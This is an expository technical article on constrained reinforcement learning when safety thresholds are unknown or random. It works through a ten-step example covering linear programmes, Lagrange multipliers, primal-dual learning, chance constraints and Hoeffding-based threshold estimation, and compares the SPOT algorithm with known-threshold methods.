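# Constrained reinforcement learning when the safety thresholds are unknown or random

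## Constrained reinforcement learning with a known threshold

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize reward while meeting a threshold on a separate safety score. Most of the theory assumes the threshold is known, but in practice it may not be. A self-driving car on an unfamiliar road, or in a country with different traffic laws, has no list of the limits that apply there, and even on a familiar road bad weather or an accident ahead can change how much distance is enough. Doctors testing a new drug do not know beforehand at which dose harm begins. Zuo and He (2025) give these examples in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* to motivate a problem in which the agent has to infer the threshold while it acts, and they propose an algorithm for it, SPOT (Stochastic Pessimistic-Optimistic Thresholding). SPOT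 takes most of its methods from algorithms for known thresholds, and its guarantees mean little unless compared with theirs.

### The decision problem

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An agent acts in episodes of H steps; H is the horizon. At each step the agent is in some state s, picks an action a, and receives a reward and a safety score, both between 0 and 1. It then moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on the step, on s and on a. A policy π lists, for every state and every step, the probability with which the agent picks each action. Write V_r(π) for the total reward that π earns in an episode on average (its value), and V_g(π) for its average total safety score. The problem is

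maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_g(π) ≥ α,

where the threshold α lies between 0 and H. Several safety measures mean several such inequalities. Many papers count costs that must stay below a limit, which is the same problem in other units: score each step as 1 minus its cost and replace the limit by H minus the limit.

In a small example, an episode has ten steps and a single state, and the agent can go fast or slow at each step. A fast step earns reward 1 and safety 0.2, and a slow step earns reward 0.4 and safety 0.9. An agent that goes fast on a share x of the steps collects total reward 4 + 6x and total safety 9 − 7x. With no constraint, it would always go fast, for a reward of 10 and a safety of 2. If total safety must be at least α = 5, x can be at most 4/7, and the best reward is 4 + 6 · 4/7, or about 7.43.

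The best policy has to randomise because 4/7 of ten steps is not a whole number. An agent with a fixed schedule could take five fast steps (safety 5.5, reward 7) but not six (safety 4.8). Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that CMDPs in general may have no optimal policy without randomness, and that the usual method of working backwards from the last step and picking the best action in each state can fail. Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the best policy may also depend on where the episode starts, which it does not when there are no constraints.

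The constraint applies to the average over episodes. Suppose the agent goes fast with probability 4/7 at each step, independently. It then takes six or more fast steps in about 56 per cent of episodes, and its total score in each of those is below 5. The policy still meets the constraint exactly. Here, "violation" means that a policy's average falls below α, so a low score in a single episode does not count.

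### Why the problem is linear

The value of a policy is an awkward function of its action probabilities. The chance of reaching a given state at step 3 depends on the choices at steps 1 and 2 multiplied together, so V_r and V_g contain products of the very quantities one wants to choose. A change of variables removes the products. The occupancy measure of a policy, q_h(s, a), is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. In these terms both values are plain weighted sums:

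V_r = Σ q_h(s, a) · r_h(s, a) and V_g = Σ q_h(s, a) · g_h(s, a),

with r_h and g_h the average reward and safety score of each state and action, and the sums running over all steps, states and actions.

To be an occupancy measure, a table of numbers q must have non-negative entries, its entries for step 1 must agree with the starting state, and the chance of being in state s at step h must equal the total chance of arriving there from step h − 1. These conditions are linear in q, as are the reward and the safety constraint, so the CMDP is a linear programme with S · A · H unknowns (S states, A actions). A standard solver finds the best q, and dividing q_h(s, a) by the total for state s at step h gives the policy.

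In the ten-step example, q_h(fast) is the chance of going fast at step h, and the programme has only one unknown, x. In general, the possible occupancy measures form a many-sided solid, and each safety constraint cuts this solid along a flat face. Changing a constraint's threshold only moves its face. Raising α moves the face inwards, which rules out some policies.

### The multiplier as a price

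Instead of forbidding unsafe policies, one can charge for them. The Lagrangian does this with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ · (V_g(π) − α).

Solving the CMDP amounts to choosing π to maximize the minimum of L over λ. If π violates the constraint, raising λ drives L down without bound; if π satisfies it, the minimum is V_r(π). Because the problem is linear in the occupancy measure, strong duality holds, so the maximization and minimization can be done in either order. We can therefore fix λ first, which leaves an unconstrained MDP with reward r + λg that backward induction can solve.

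In the example, the Lagrangian is 4 + 4λ + (6 − 7λ)x. Going fast all the time maximizes it when λ is below 6/7, giving 10 − 3λ, and going slow all the time maximizes it when λ is above 6/7, giving 4 + 4λ. The two values are equal at λ = 6/7, where both are 7.43, the same as the constrained optimum. The agent loses 6/7 of a unit of reward for each extra unit of threshold, because it must cut its share of fast steps by 1/7.

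Tercan and Ozay use the linear programme to show that, in larger problems too, lowering the threshold by δ raises the best achievable reward by at most λδ. In the example, lowering α from 5 to 4 gains exactly 6/7. Lowering it from 5 to 1 gains only 2.57, below the bound of 3.43, because the constraint stops mattering once α falls below 2. By the same inequality, raising the threshold lowers the best reward by at least λ per unit. In the example the loss stays at 6/7 per unit up to α = 9, beyond which no policy qualifies. In a general CMDP the loss per unit can grow as the threshold rises, because the agent first makes the changes that lose the least reward for each unit of threshold.

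For the multiplier to be of any use in an algorithm it has to be finite, and the Slater condition secures that. It requires some policy that meets every threshold with room to spare, and the room is the safety margin. The argument is short. At the optimal price, no policy scores higher on the Lagrangian than the optimum itself, and that includes the strictly safe policy. Its reward plus λ times its margin is therefore at most the optimal reward, which gives

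λ ≤ (optimal reward − reward of the strictly safe policy) / safety margin.

*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the bound in this form. In the example, the all-slow policy has safety 9, a margin of 4 and reward 4, so the bound is 3.43/4 ≈ 6/7, which equals the true Lagrange multiplier. Algorithms often have to use a looser bound, H divided by the margin, which is 2.5 here. At α = 8.9, the margin would be 0.1 and the looser bound 100, although the true multiplier would still be 6/7. A small margin thus makes guarantees much worse even when the problem is no harder, and an agent that does not know the threshold does not know its margin either.

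### Alternating updates of policy and multiplier

Primal-dual learning looks for the policy and the price together. ("Primal" refers to the policy, "dual" to the multiplier.) After each episode the algorithm makes two small adjustments:

- The policy shifts towards actions with a high expected total of r + λg from that step on. The algorithm multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of a step size η times that total, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.
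- The multiplier moves by η · (α − V_g(π)). It rises when the policy falls short of the threshold and falls when the policy exceeds it, and the algorithm keeps it between 0 and a cap.

The table shows this procedure applied to the ten-step example, using exact values to avoid estimation error. Both step sizes are 0.5, the cap is 10, and the run starts with an even split between fast and slow and a Lagrange multiplier of zero.

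| Episode | Multiplier λ | Share of fast steps | Safety (α = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.57 | 4.98 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 4.03 |
| 6 | 1.38 | 0.76 | 3.70 |
| 8 | 2.56 | 0.63 | 4.57 |
| 10 | 2.47 | 0.33 | 6.71 |

Safety stays below 5 from the second episode through the eighth. The multiplier passes its correct value of 6/7 by episode 6 but keeps rising until safety recovers, when it is about three times too high. The policy then becomes much more cautious than the threshold requires. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, explain that the plain method behaves this way in general. Its policies are right on average over the run, but the latest one may keep circling the solution without converging.

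The cap on the multiplier needs to be somewhat larger than the ratio in the Slater bound. Efroni and colleagues set it equal to that ratio and remark that a larger value would also work. In the example the ratio is 6/7, and at that multiplier fast and slow steps are equally good, so only a higher cap lets the multiplier push the policy back towards slow steps.

### Counting lost reward and violations

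Researchers evaluate a learning agent by the running total of its mistakes over T episodes. Let π_t be the policy in episode t and V_r* the reward of the best policy that meets the true threshold.

- Reward regret is the sum of V_r* − V_r(π_t) over all episodes.
- Weak violation is the sum of α − V_g(π_t). An episode with safety to spare contributes a negative term and cancels part of an unsafe one.
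- Strong violation sums α − V_g(π_t) over the unsafe episodes only, so nothing cancels.

With several safety measures one takes the measure with the largest total. Some papers use the words "soft" and "hard" for weak and strong.

Measuring an agent's performance requires both regret and violation, because an agent that ignores the constraint can have negative regret. In the example, an agent that always goes fast ignores the constraint and earns 10 per episode, so its regret is −2.57 per episode.

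Weak and strong violation can differ after only two episodes. In the first, the agent goes fast on 5/7 of the steps, for a safety of 4 and a reward of 8.29. In the second, it goes fast on 3/7, for a safety of 6 and a reward of 6.57. The shortfall of 1 and the surplus of 1 cancel, so weak violation is zero. The rewards average 7.43, so regret is also zero. Strong violation counts only the shortfall, so it is 1. If the agent alternates like this for T episodes, the weak measures stay at zero and strong violation grows to T/2. Weak violation never exceeds strong violation, so a bound on strong violation also bounds weak violation. In the ten episodes used for the table, strong violation is about 5.5 and weak violation about 2.7, and the weak total was shrinking when the run stopped.

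The right measure depends on whether harm in the application averages out. Weak violation suits a budget, such as energy use over a year, where low use in one month offsets high use in another. It does not suit driving because, as Müller and colleagues observe, excessive caution in the next episode does nothing about a crash in this one. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) give automated anaesthesia as another example, since a few severe breaches may do irreversible damage. The algorithm they designed in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs via Decaying Safety Margins* has a strong violation that barely grows with T.

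### Learning from samples

The run in the table used the exact transition probabilities, average rewards and average safety scores. A real learner does not know these and has to estimate all three from what it observes.

A confidence interval attaches a margin of error to such an estimate. For scores between 0 and 1, the margin usually comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n independent observations lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true mean. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.14 after 100 observations and 0.07 after 400, so halving the margin takes four times the data. Efroni and colleagues need their intervals to hold at once for every state, action, step and episode, so they divide δ among all these cases. This widens the intervals only slightly, because the margin depends on δ only through a logarithm. For transition probabilities they use the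 empirical Bernstein inequality, a refinement that gives a narrower margin when the observations vary little.

Optimism under uncertainty means acting as if every unknown quantity had the most favourable value in its interval, which for rewards and safety scores is the estimate plus its margin. The agent then never excludes the truly best policy from the set it considers safe, and never undervalues it. If the policy that looks best turns out to be worse than it looked, the agent has gathered data where it knew little, so the same mistake is smaller next time. An error after n observations is of order 1/√n, and summing these errors gives the typical growth rate of √T, since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is less than 2√T.

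Optimism about safety can lead the agent to violate the constraint. Suppose that in the example both safety estimates are correct, but the agent adds an optimistic margin of 0.07 to each. It then overestimates every policy's safety by 0.7 per episode, goes fast on 67 per cent of the steps, and achieves a true safety of only 4.3. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) combines optimism about reward with pessimism about safety. With high probability, this avoids all violations if the agent starts with a policy known to be strictly safe.

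### The known-threshold baseline

Efroni and colleagues combined these ingredients and analysed an agent that knows α exactly. Beyond that, the agent knows only the CMDP's size and horizon and, for the Lagrangian methods, the ratio from the Slater bound. Their main result is that reward regret and weak violation both grow no faster than order √T over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bounds on total regret and violation grow only about tenfold, and the bounds per episode shrink towards zero.

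Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms. Two of them, OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus, solve an optimistic linear programme before every episode. Their √T bounds hold even for the strong measures, with a leading term of √(S·N·H⁴·T), where N is the number of transitions with non-zero probability and is at most S²A. The other two, OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP, use the Lagrangian, and the researchers could bound only their weak measures. They suspected that this difference came from the algorithms and not just the proof. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) likewise attributes it to the algorithms' oscillating updates, which keep individual policies from being even approximately safe.

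OptPrimalDual-CMDP has a weaker guarantee but needs less computation. In every episode, OptCMDP solves a linear programme with on the order of S²AH unknowns, and OptCMDP-bonus solves one with on the order of SAH, which becomes impractical when there are many states. OptPrimalDual-CMDP needs no linear programme, only an evaluation of the current policy and the two updates. However, its bounds depend on the Slater ratio ρ. With m constraints, the regret bound gains a term of order (1 + mρ)·√(H⁴T), and the violation bound carries a factor of 1 + 1/ρ. The regret guarantee is therefore weaker when the strictly safe policy earns much less reward than the optimal policy and satisfies the constraints by only a small margin.

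These worst-case bounds are loose for small problems. The ten-step example has one state, two actions and H = 10, so the leading term for OptCMDP is about 141√T. No safe policy in the example can lose more than 3.43 of reward per episode, so the regret bound gives no information about such policies until roughly 1,700 episodes have passed, even ignoring constants and logarithms. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) reduces the dependence on problem size. Its leading regret term, √(SAH³T), still grows as √T but is smaller than the worst case of Efroni and colleagues by a factor of S√H. Its bound also includes terms that reflect how precisely the algorithm solves each episode's planning problem.

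OptPrimalDual-CMDP uses the threshold α only in the multiplier update, where it compares α with the policy's estimated safety. Zuo and He name OptPrimalDual-CMDP as the closest existing algorithm to SPOT, which replaces α with an estimate in that comparison.

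## What an unknown or random threshold can mean

How an agent should estimate the threshold α depends on whether α is fixed or random. Suppose a driving agent has collected many readings of α, the total its safety score must reach, and they are spread evenly between 3 and 7. The threshold may be fixed at 5 and the sensor noisy, or the sensor may be perfect and the threshold may change from day to day with the weather. Both cases produce the same spread of readings, but a policy with an average safety score of 5 always complies if the threshold is fixed and falls short on half of all days if it varies.

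### Five different constraints

Write α̃ for the threshold that applies in one particular episode, and α for its mean. The phrase "unknown threshold" can stand for any of these constraints:

- **A fixed number that nobody tells the agent:** V_g(π) ≥ α. An example is the speed limit on a road with illegible signs. Readings differ from α only through measurement error.
- **A random number whose mean the agent must meet:** V_g(π) ≥ E[α̃], where E denotes the average over draws. This suits a quota that changes every month when only the yearly total counts.
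- **A random number that the agent must meet with a stated probability:** P(V_g(π) ≥ α̃) ≥ p. This is a chance constraint. It suits a road whose grip varies, where the driver accepts a small risk of having misjudged it.
- **A random number that the agent sees before each episode:** V_g(π_a) ≥ a for every possible value a, where π_a is the policy the agent uses after seeing a. A weather report before departure works this way.
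- **A number that depends on state and action:** E[Σ g_h(s_h, a_h)] ≥ E[Σ α_h(s_h, a_h)]. Each step has its own threshold, for instance a larger safe distance near a school, and the agent's route determines which thresholds add up.

The two main papers on stochastic thresholds differ on what a random threshold means. Zuo and colleagues, who designed the algorithm with near-constant strong violation, study a setting where the agent receives a reading of the threshold at every step. The readings do not depend on state or action, and the agent must meet their mean. A fixed, known threshold is the special case in which all readings are equal.

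Zuo and He state the constraint the same way, as V_g(π) ≥ α with a single number α. But their agent receives a separate threshold for each state and action it visits, and their proofs sum these thresholds over an episode, which matches the state-and-action constraint. The two versions are consistent only if the thresholds are small enough. Zuo and He let each threshold lie anywhere between 0 and H, so with H = 10, the thresholds in one episode could add up to 100, while the episode's safety score cannot exceed 10.

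A guarantee on the mean covers the fixed threshold, provided the measurement errors average out to zero. It also covers the random threshold when the constraint uses its mean, and the threshold that depends on state and action if the guarantee concerns the sum of the thresholds. It does not cover the chance constraint or the threshold revealed in advance. Zuo and He remark that, with high probability, their pessimistic thresholds (estimate plus margin of error) are "upper bounds for all possible thresholds", but their theorem supports this only for the mean. For example, if α̃ is uniform between 3 and 7, the pessimistic threshold approaches 5 as readings accumulate, while half of all draws are above 5.

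Both papers measure violation as a shortfall from the mean threshold, so a policy with safety 5 has zero weak and strong violation. But its shortfalls from the thresholds actually drawn add up to about T/2 over T episodes. Even a bound on strong violation therefore allows regular failures if the threshold varies and each day's threshold matters.

### Meeting the mean or meeting most draws

In the ten-step example, an agent that goes fast on a share x of the steps earns reward 4 + 6x and safety 9 − 7x. Let the threshold α̃ be uniform between 3 and 7, and let the agent choose its policy without seeing the draw. A policy with safety 5 meets the mean threshold and earns reward 7.43. It falls short in the half of episodes where α̃ exceeds 5. The average shortfall is 1 in those episodes, or 0.5 over all episodes.

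To meet the threshold in 95 per cent of episodes, the policy's safety must reach the 95th percentile of α̃, which is 3 + 0.95 · 4 = 6.8. The agent can then go fast on only 31 per cent of the steps, and its reward drops to 5.89. To meet the threshold in every episode, the policy needs a safety of 7, which lowers its reward to 5.71.

If the agent knows the distribution of α̃, a chance constraint on the threshold is thus an ordinary constraint with a higher number on the right-hand side, and the linear programme keeps its form. Most chance constraints are harder. *Parallel Randomized Algorithm for Chance Constrained Program* (2019) classes the general problem, in which the decision and the random quantity can interact in any way, as NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method for solving every case is known or expected. A random threshold avoids this difficulty because the random quantity stands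 alone on one side of the inequality and the policy does not affect its distribution. Specialists in stochastic programming call this a random right-hand side.

A close relative has random safety scores and a known threshold. Xia, Liu and Lisser (2023), in *Distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process with Kullback-Leibler divergence*, study it for a family of distributions that includes the normal. For a required probability above one half, their chance constraint becomes

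average safety − z · (standard deviation of the policy's safety) ≥ threshold,

where z depends on the required probability. The standard deviation varies from policy to policy, because some policies rely more than others on actions with uncertain scores. If the only random element is an offset common to all policies, as with a random threshold, the standard deviation is the same for every policy. The formula then simply raises the threshold by a fixed amount.

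Xia and colleagues also allow for a distribution that the agent knows only approximately. They require the constraint to hold for every distribution within a set Kullback-Leibler divergence of a reference distribution. This is equivalent to requiring a higher probability under the reference distribution. For a divergence of 0.01, the required probability rises from 95 per cent to about 97.5 per cent. In the example, the agent would need a safety of 6.9 instead of 6.8, and its reward would fall from 5.89 to 5.80.

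When there are several thresholds, the stated probability can apply to each one separately or to all of them together. The second requirement is stricter, because two independent thresholds that are each met in 95 per cent of episodes are both met in only about 90 per cent. Xia and colleagues obtain a convex problem when each constraint has its own probability, but a non-convex one when a single probability covers them all.

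A chance constraint can be looser than a constraint on the mean. Let α̃ be 4.8 in 95 per cent of episodes and 8.8 in the rest, so that its mean is again 5. Safety of 4.8 satisfies the 95 per cent requirement, and the agent can earn 7.60, more than it could under the mean constraint. It then falls short by 4 in the rare episodes, which the chance constraint ignores. The mean constraint gives those episodes some weight, though too little to make them safe. An agent that had to meet the threshold in every episode would need safety of 8.8 and would earn 4.17.

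The two constraints also need different data. Imperfect readings are enough to learn a mean, because measurement errors cancel in an average, but the errors also widen the spread of the readings, which distorts a percentile. Suppose the true threshold is fixed at 5 and a poor sensor spreads the readings between 3 and 7. An agent that mistakes this spread for real variation in the threshold will aim for a safety of 6.8 and lose 1.54 of reward per episode unnecessarily. To use a chance constraint sensibly, the agent must know how much of the spread comes from the sensor.

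### Random thresholds and random episodes

So far, the chance constraint has compared the threshold with a policy's average safety. A single episode's safety total is also random, even when the threshold is known. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) places the chance constraint on that total. In the units used here, the total must reach a known threshold with a stated probability.

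This constraint breaks the linear structure, as the ten-step example shows. Suppose the threshold is known to be 5 and at least 95 per cent of episodes must reach it. Going fast for the first five steps and slow for the last five is safe, because it scores 5.5 every time, and so is the reverse order. The policy that goes fast with probability 1/2 at every step has an occupancy measure halfway between those of these two policies. It is unsafe, because it takes six or more fast steps in 38 per cent of episodes, and each of those episodes scores below 5. The set of safe policies is therefore not convex, and a linear programme cannot describe it.

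An agent can do better by tracking its remaining safety budget. For example, it may choose at random until it has taken five fast steps and go slow from then on. Lu and Yi therefore let the policy depend on the remaining budget as well as the state. They round the budget so that any error falls on the safe side, then compute the probability of exceeding it by a backward recursion over the steps, much like the one for ordinary values. The agent estimates the transition probabilities once, with margins of error, and can use them to check the safety of any policy.

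Lu and Yi show that the number of samples this takes grows as 1/ε² + 1/ρ², where ε is the tolerated loss of reward and ρ is the margin by which the comparison policy stays below the permitted probability of violation. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better in the worst case. Their result assumes a solver for the planning problem, which they do not claim runs in polynomial time. Mcmahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives a polynomial-time approximation algorithm that covers chance constraints, constraints on averages, and constraints that must hold with certainty. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) puts a multiplier on the probability of violation, but its analysis covers only locally optimal solutions.

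A chance constraint on the episode's score also ignores how far the score falls below the threshold. In the example, the agent could take exactly five fast steps in 95 per cent of episodes and go fast throughout in the other 5 per cent. It would satisfy the constraint and earn 7.15 on average, but its safety score would be 2 in every failed episode. If the threshold is also random and the agent cannot observe it, budget tracking becomes less useful, because the agent can calculate how much safety it has collected but not how much more it needs.

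### Seeing the threshold first

If the agent sees α̃ before each episode, it can adjust its speed to each draw. When the threshold is 3, it can go fast on 6/7 of the steps and earn 9.14. When the threshold is 7, it can go fast on 2/7 of the steps and earn 5.71. With these adjustments, it always complies and its reward still averages 7.43.

| Requirement | Agent sees α̃ first | Average safety | Average reward |
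|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the mean | No | 5 | 7.43 |
| Meet 95% of draws | No | 6.8 | 5.89 |
| Meet every draw | No | 7 | 5.71 |
| Meet every draw | Yes | 5 | 7.43 |

An agent that must meet every threshold drawn therefore earns 1.71 more reward per episode when it can see the threshold, because otherwise it has to prepare for a threshold of 7 every time.

The equality between the first and last rows depends on how the best reward, R(α), varies with the threshold α. In the example, R(α) is 10 for thresholds up to 2 and (82 − 6α)/7 for thresholds from 2 to 9. It is a straight line between 3 and 7, so the average of R(α̃) equals R at the average threshold.

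In general R is concave, which means that it lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between the best policies for two thresholds a and b. Its average safety is at least (a + b)/2, and its average reward is halfway between R(a) and R(b). By a lemma that Zuo and colleagues take from Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook on CMDPs, some ordinary policy achieves the same averages. The best policy for the threshold (a + b)/2 must therefore earn at least as much reward.

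It follows that the average of R(α̃) is never higher than R(α), so an agent that complies with every revealed threshold earns, on average, no more than one that only has to meet the mean threshold. Tercan and Ozay show similarly that an agent that must comply from each random starting state separately earns no more than one that must comply on average over them. Both results hold because the best value of a linear programme is concave in the numbers on the right-hand side of its constraints.

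Meeting each revealed threshold gives a strictly lower average reward than meeting only the mean when the possible thresholds extend across a bend in R. Let α̃ be 1 or 9 with equal probability. The mean is still 5, and an agent that only has to meet the mean earns 7.43. An agent that meets each revealed threshold earns 10 when the threshold is 1 and 4 when it is 9, for an average of 7. It loses 0.43 because going fast all the time exceeds the threshold of 1 by one unit of safety. Under the mean constraint, that surplus would count towards the episodes with a threshold of 9. In larger CMDPs, R usually has many bends, one wherever the multiplier changes. There is no loss if a single multiplier is right for all possible thresholds.

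Having to meet the threshold in every episode reduces the reward. Seeing the threshold does not, since the agent can always ignore it. Meeting it every time may also be impossible. If α̃ is uniform between 0 and 10, its mean of 5 is easy to meet, but in one episode out of ten it exceeds 9, the highest safety that any policy in the example can reach. Even when the agent can comply, it has to learn a family of policies that includes a suitable one for every threshold it may see.

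### Turning an unknown threshold into a known one

When the agent only has to meet a mean, a short calculation removes the unknown threshold altogether. The calculation is a direct derivation from the definitions and not a result of Zuo and He. Suppose that at every step, whatever the agent does, it receives a reading whose mean is α. Subtract a tenth of the reading from the safety score of that step, or in general 1/H of it, and call the result the net score:

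u_h = g_h − (reading at step h)/H.

Over an episode of H steps, the subtracted parts add up to α on average. Hence V_u(π) = V_g(π) − α for every policy π, and the constraint V_g(π) ≥ α is the same as

V_u(π) ≥ 0.

This is an ordinary CMDP with a known threshold of zero and a safety score that the agent has to learn. In the example with α = 5, the net score averages 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for a fast step and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for a slow one. The total is 4 − 7x, which is non-negative exactly when x is at most 4/7, as before.

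Standard algorithms expect scores between 0 and 1, but the net score lies between −1 and 1. Adding 1 to each net score and halving the result puts it in the expected range and changes the threshold to H/2, which is 5 here. Fast and slow steps then score 0.35 and 0.7 on average, and the limit is still x = 4/7. The readings only need to be independent between episodes. Within an episode, they can depend on the safety scores and on each other, because Efroni and colleagues estimate the score of each state and action separately for each step, so each estimate gains at most one observation per episode.

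Thresholds attached to states and actions are just as easy to remove. Here each step has its own threshold, and the agent subtracts the whole reading for the state and action it has just visited:

u_h(s, a) = g_h(s, a) − α_h(s, a).

Requiring total safety to reach the total of the thresholds again gives V_u(π) ≥ 0. Suppose a fast step has a threshold of 0.6 and a slow step has one of 0.4. The net scores are −0.4 and 0.5, so the total is 5 − 9x and the agent can go fast on 5/9 of the steps, for a reward of 7.33. Slow steps make up for fast ones, so its total safety is 5.11, equal to the total of the thresholds it encounters. If every step had to meet its own threshold, the agent could never go fast, and its reward would be 4.

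This is less useful when the thresholds are large. If step thresholds lie between 0 and 1, a bound for the rescaled problem doubles when converted back. If they can be as large as H, as in Zuo and He's definition, the net score ranges from −H to 1, and the bound grows by a factor of H + 1.

### Is the unknown threshold a new problem?

Zuo and He may well have been the first to state the problem in this form. They write that all earlier work assumes known thresholds and that SPOT is the first algorithm with guarantees when they are unknown. But if readings arrive at every step and their means stay fixed, the subtraction turns the problem into one that Efroni and colleagues had solved in 2020. Their OptCMDP algorithm can run on the net scores without modification, and its √T bounds on regret and strong violation carry over, so one should expect the √T rate to hold when the threshold is unknown.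 Zuo and He prove the same rate for SPOT, but only with weak violation, although SPOT doesn't need a linear programme.

Zuo and colleagues seem to have anticipated this kind of objection. In the introduction to an appendix, they say they will analyze the "non-degenerate nature" of the problem with stochastic thresholds. The appendix contains formal definitions and a bound on the error of the averaged readings, neither of which addresses the subtraction.

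Keeping the threshold separate is still useful because the agent can then treat it differently from the safety score, for example with more caution. SPOT is always optimistic about safety scores but can be pessimistic about the threshold. An agent that receives only the net score has a single margin of error, which it must add or subtract as a whole. Suppose the true threshold is 5, the estimates are correct, and the margins are 0.7 for the safety total and 0.5 for the threshold. An agent that is optimistic about both considers a policy acceptable if its true safety is at least 4.5 − 0.7 = 3.8. With a pessimistic threshold, the minimum is 5.5 − 0.7 = 4.8, much closer to 5. Pessimism about both would require 5.5 + 0.7 = 6.2, which is safe but may rule out every policy early in training, when the margins are large.

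Separate estimates can also use data from different periods. SPOT estimates thresholds from a window of recent episodes and safety scores from all episodes. When a car crosses a border, for example, the speed limit changes but the brakes work as before. With net scores, the agent would have to keep or discard its old data on braking and speed limits together.

A third advantage arises when the threshold is the same in all states. Zuo and colleagues average every threshold reading the agent has received, which makes 1,000 readings after 100 episodes of ten steps. An agent that merges threshold and score may have only 50 observations of the net score of one action at one step. If the readings are independent, the pooled average has a margin of error about 4.5 times smaller.

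These advantages concern estimation, and the subtraction gives a baseline for judging them. A method designed for unknown thresholds should outperform a known-threshold algorithm run on net scores, or at least need less computation. This comparison is possible only if the agent receives threshold readings regardless of what it does. An agent that learns about the threshold only from an alarm when it exceeds it, or from watching people who respect it, has no reading to subtract.

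## Estimating a threshold from noisy readings, fixed or moving

If an agent receives threshold readings regardless of its actions, it can estimate the threshold by averaging them. When the mean of the readings is fixed, the average converges to it at a known rate. But if the mean moves, old readings bias the estimate towards outdated values, and the agent has to decide how much of its data to discard.

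### The plain average

Take n independent readings between 0 and B with mean α. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that their average is too high by ε or more. The proof has three steps:

- For any s > 0, the average is too high by at least ε exactly when exp(s · Σ(reading − α)) is at least exp(snε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c.
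- Because the readings are independent, the mean of that exponential is a product of n factors, one for each reading. Each factor is at most exp(s²B²/8), a bound that holds for any random number confined to an interval of length B.
- The probability is therefore at most exp(ns²B²/8 − snε). This is smallest at s = 4ε/B², where it equals exp(−2nε²/B²).

The same bound holds for an average that is too low, so the probability of an error in either direction is at most twice as large. Setting 2 · exp(−2nε²/B²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin of error:

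ε = B · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

If readings lie between 0 and 10, the margin at 95 per cent confidence is 1.36 after 100 readings and 0.14 after 10,000. In the ten-step example, raising the threshold by one unit lowers the reward by 6/7 of a unit. An agent that, to be safe, adds the margin to its estimated threshold therefore loses about 1.16 units of reward per episode after 100 readings and 0.12 after 10,000.

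Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the readings, so its margin must cover the worst case, where readings jump between 0 and 10. If the readings are spread evenly between 3 and 7, their average after 100 readings is typically within 0.23 of the mean. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses this smaller spread, but it doesn't help at first. After 100 readings its margin is about 1.38, because it includes a correction for not knowing the true spread. That correction shrinks as 1/n, faster than the rest of the margin. After 1,000 readings the margin is 0.21, half of Hoeffding's, and after 10,000 it is 0.04, a third of Hoeffding's.

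Both inequalities assume independent readings. Suppose the agent receives ten readings in each of 100 episodes. If the threshold is fixed and each reading has its own sensor error, the agent has 1,000 independent readings and a margin of 0.43. If the threshold changes from one episode to the next and the sensor is perfect, the ten readings in an episode are identical, so the agent has only 100 independent readings and a margin of 1.36. An agent that counted all 1,000 would report a margin about a third of the correct size. More data does not correct a sensor that always reads 0.5 too low, because the margin shrinks to zero while the average stays biased by 0.5.

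A learning agent also uses its estimate repeatedly, and a margin that holds with 95 per cent probability after 100 readings may fail at some other time. The usual remedy is a union bound, which uses the fact that the probability of any of several errors occurring is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. To be right in all of 10,000 episodes with at least 95 per cent probability, the agent allows each episode a failure probability of 0.05/10,000. The margin after 100 readings then grows from 1.36 to 2.54, which is less than double, although the allowed failure probability is 10,000 times smaller.

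### Separate averages for every state, action and step

Zuo and He let the threshold depend on the state, the action and the step, so they cannot pool all readings. For each constraint they keep a separate average for every combination of the three, and use only recent episodes. In episode t, the estimate for state s, action a and step h is

(sum of the readings received at s, a, h in the latest W_t episodes) / N,

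where N is the number of visits to that combination in those episodes. The window length is W_t = ⌊γt⌋, which means γt rounded down, for a constant γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 1/2, the agent uses the latest 50 episodes in episode 100 and the latest 500 in episode 1,000. With γ = 1, it uses everything, which is the ordinary average.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these estimates is within

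min{H, √(4H² · ln(mSAHT/δ) / N)}

of its mean throughout the run. Here m is the number of constraints, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the horizon and T the number of episodes. The H² appears because Zuo and He allow each reading to lie anywhere between 0 and H. The product mSAHT counts the estimates that have to be right at once: one per constraint, state, action, step and episode. Zuo and He apply Hoeffding's inequality to each with a failure probability of δ/(mSAHT) and add the probabilities up. They also need to cover the possible values of N, because Hoeffding's inequality is about a fixed number of readings and here that number depends on where the agent went.

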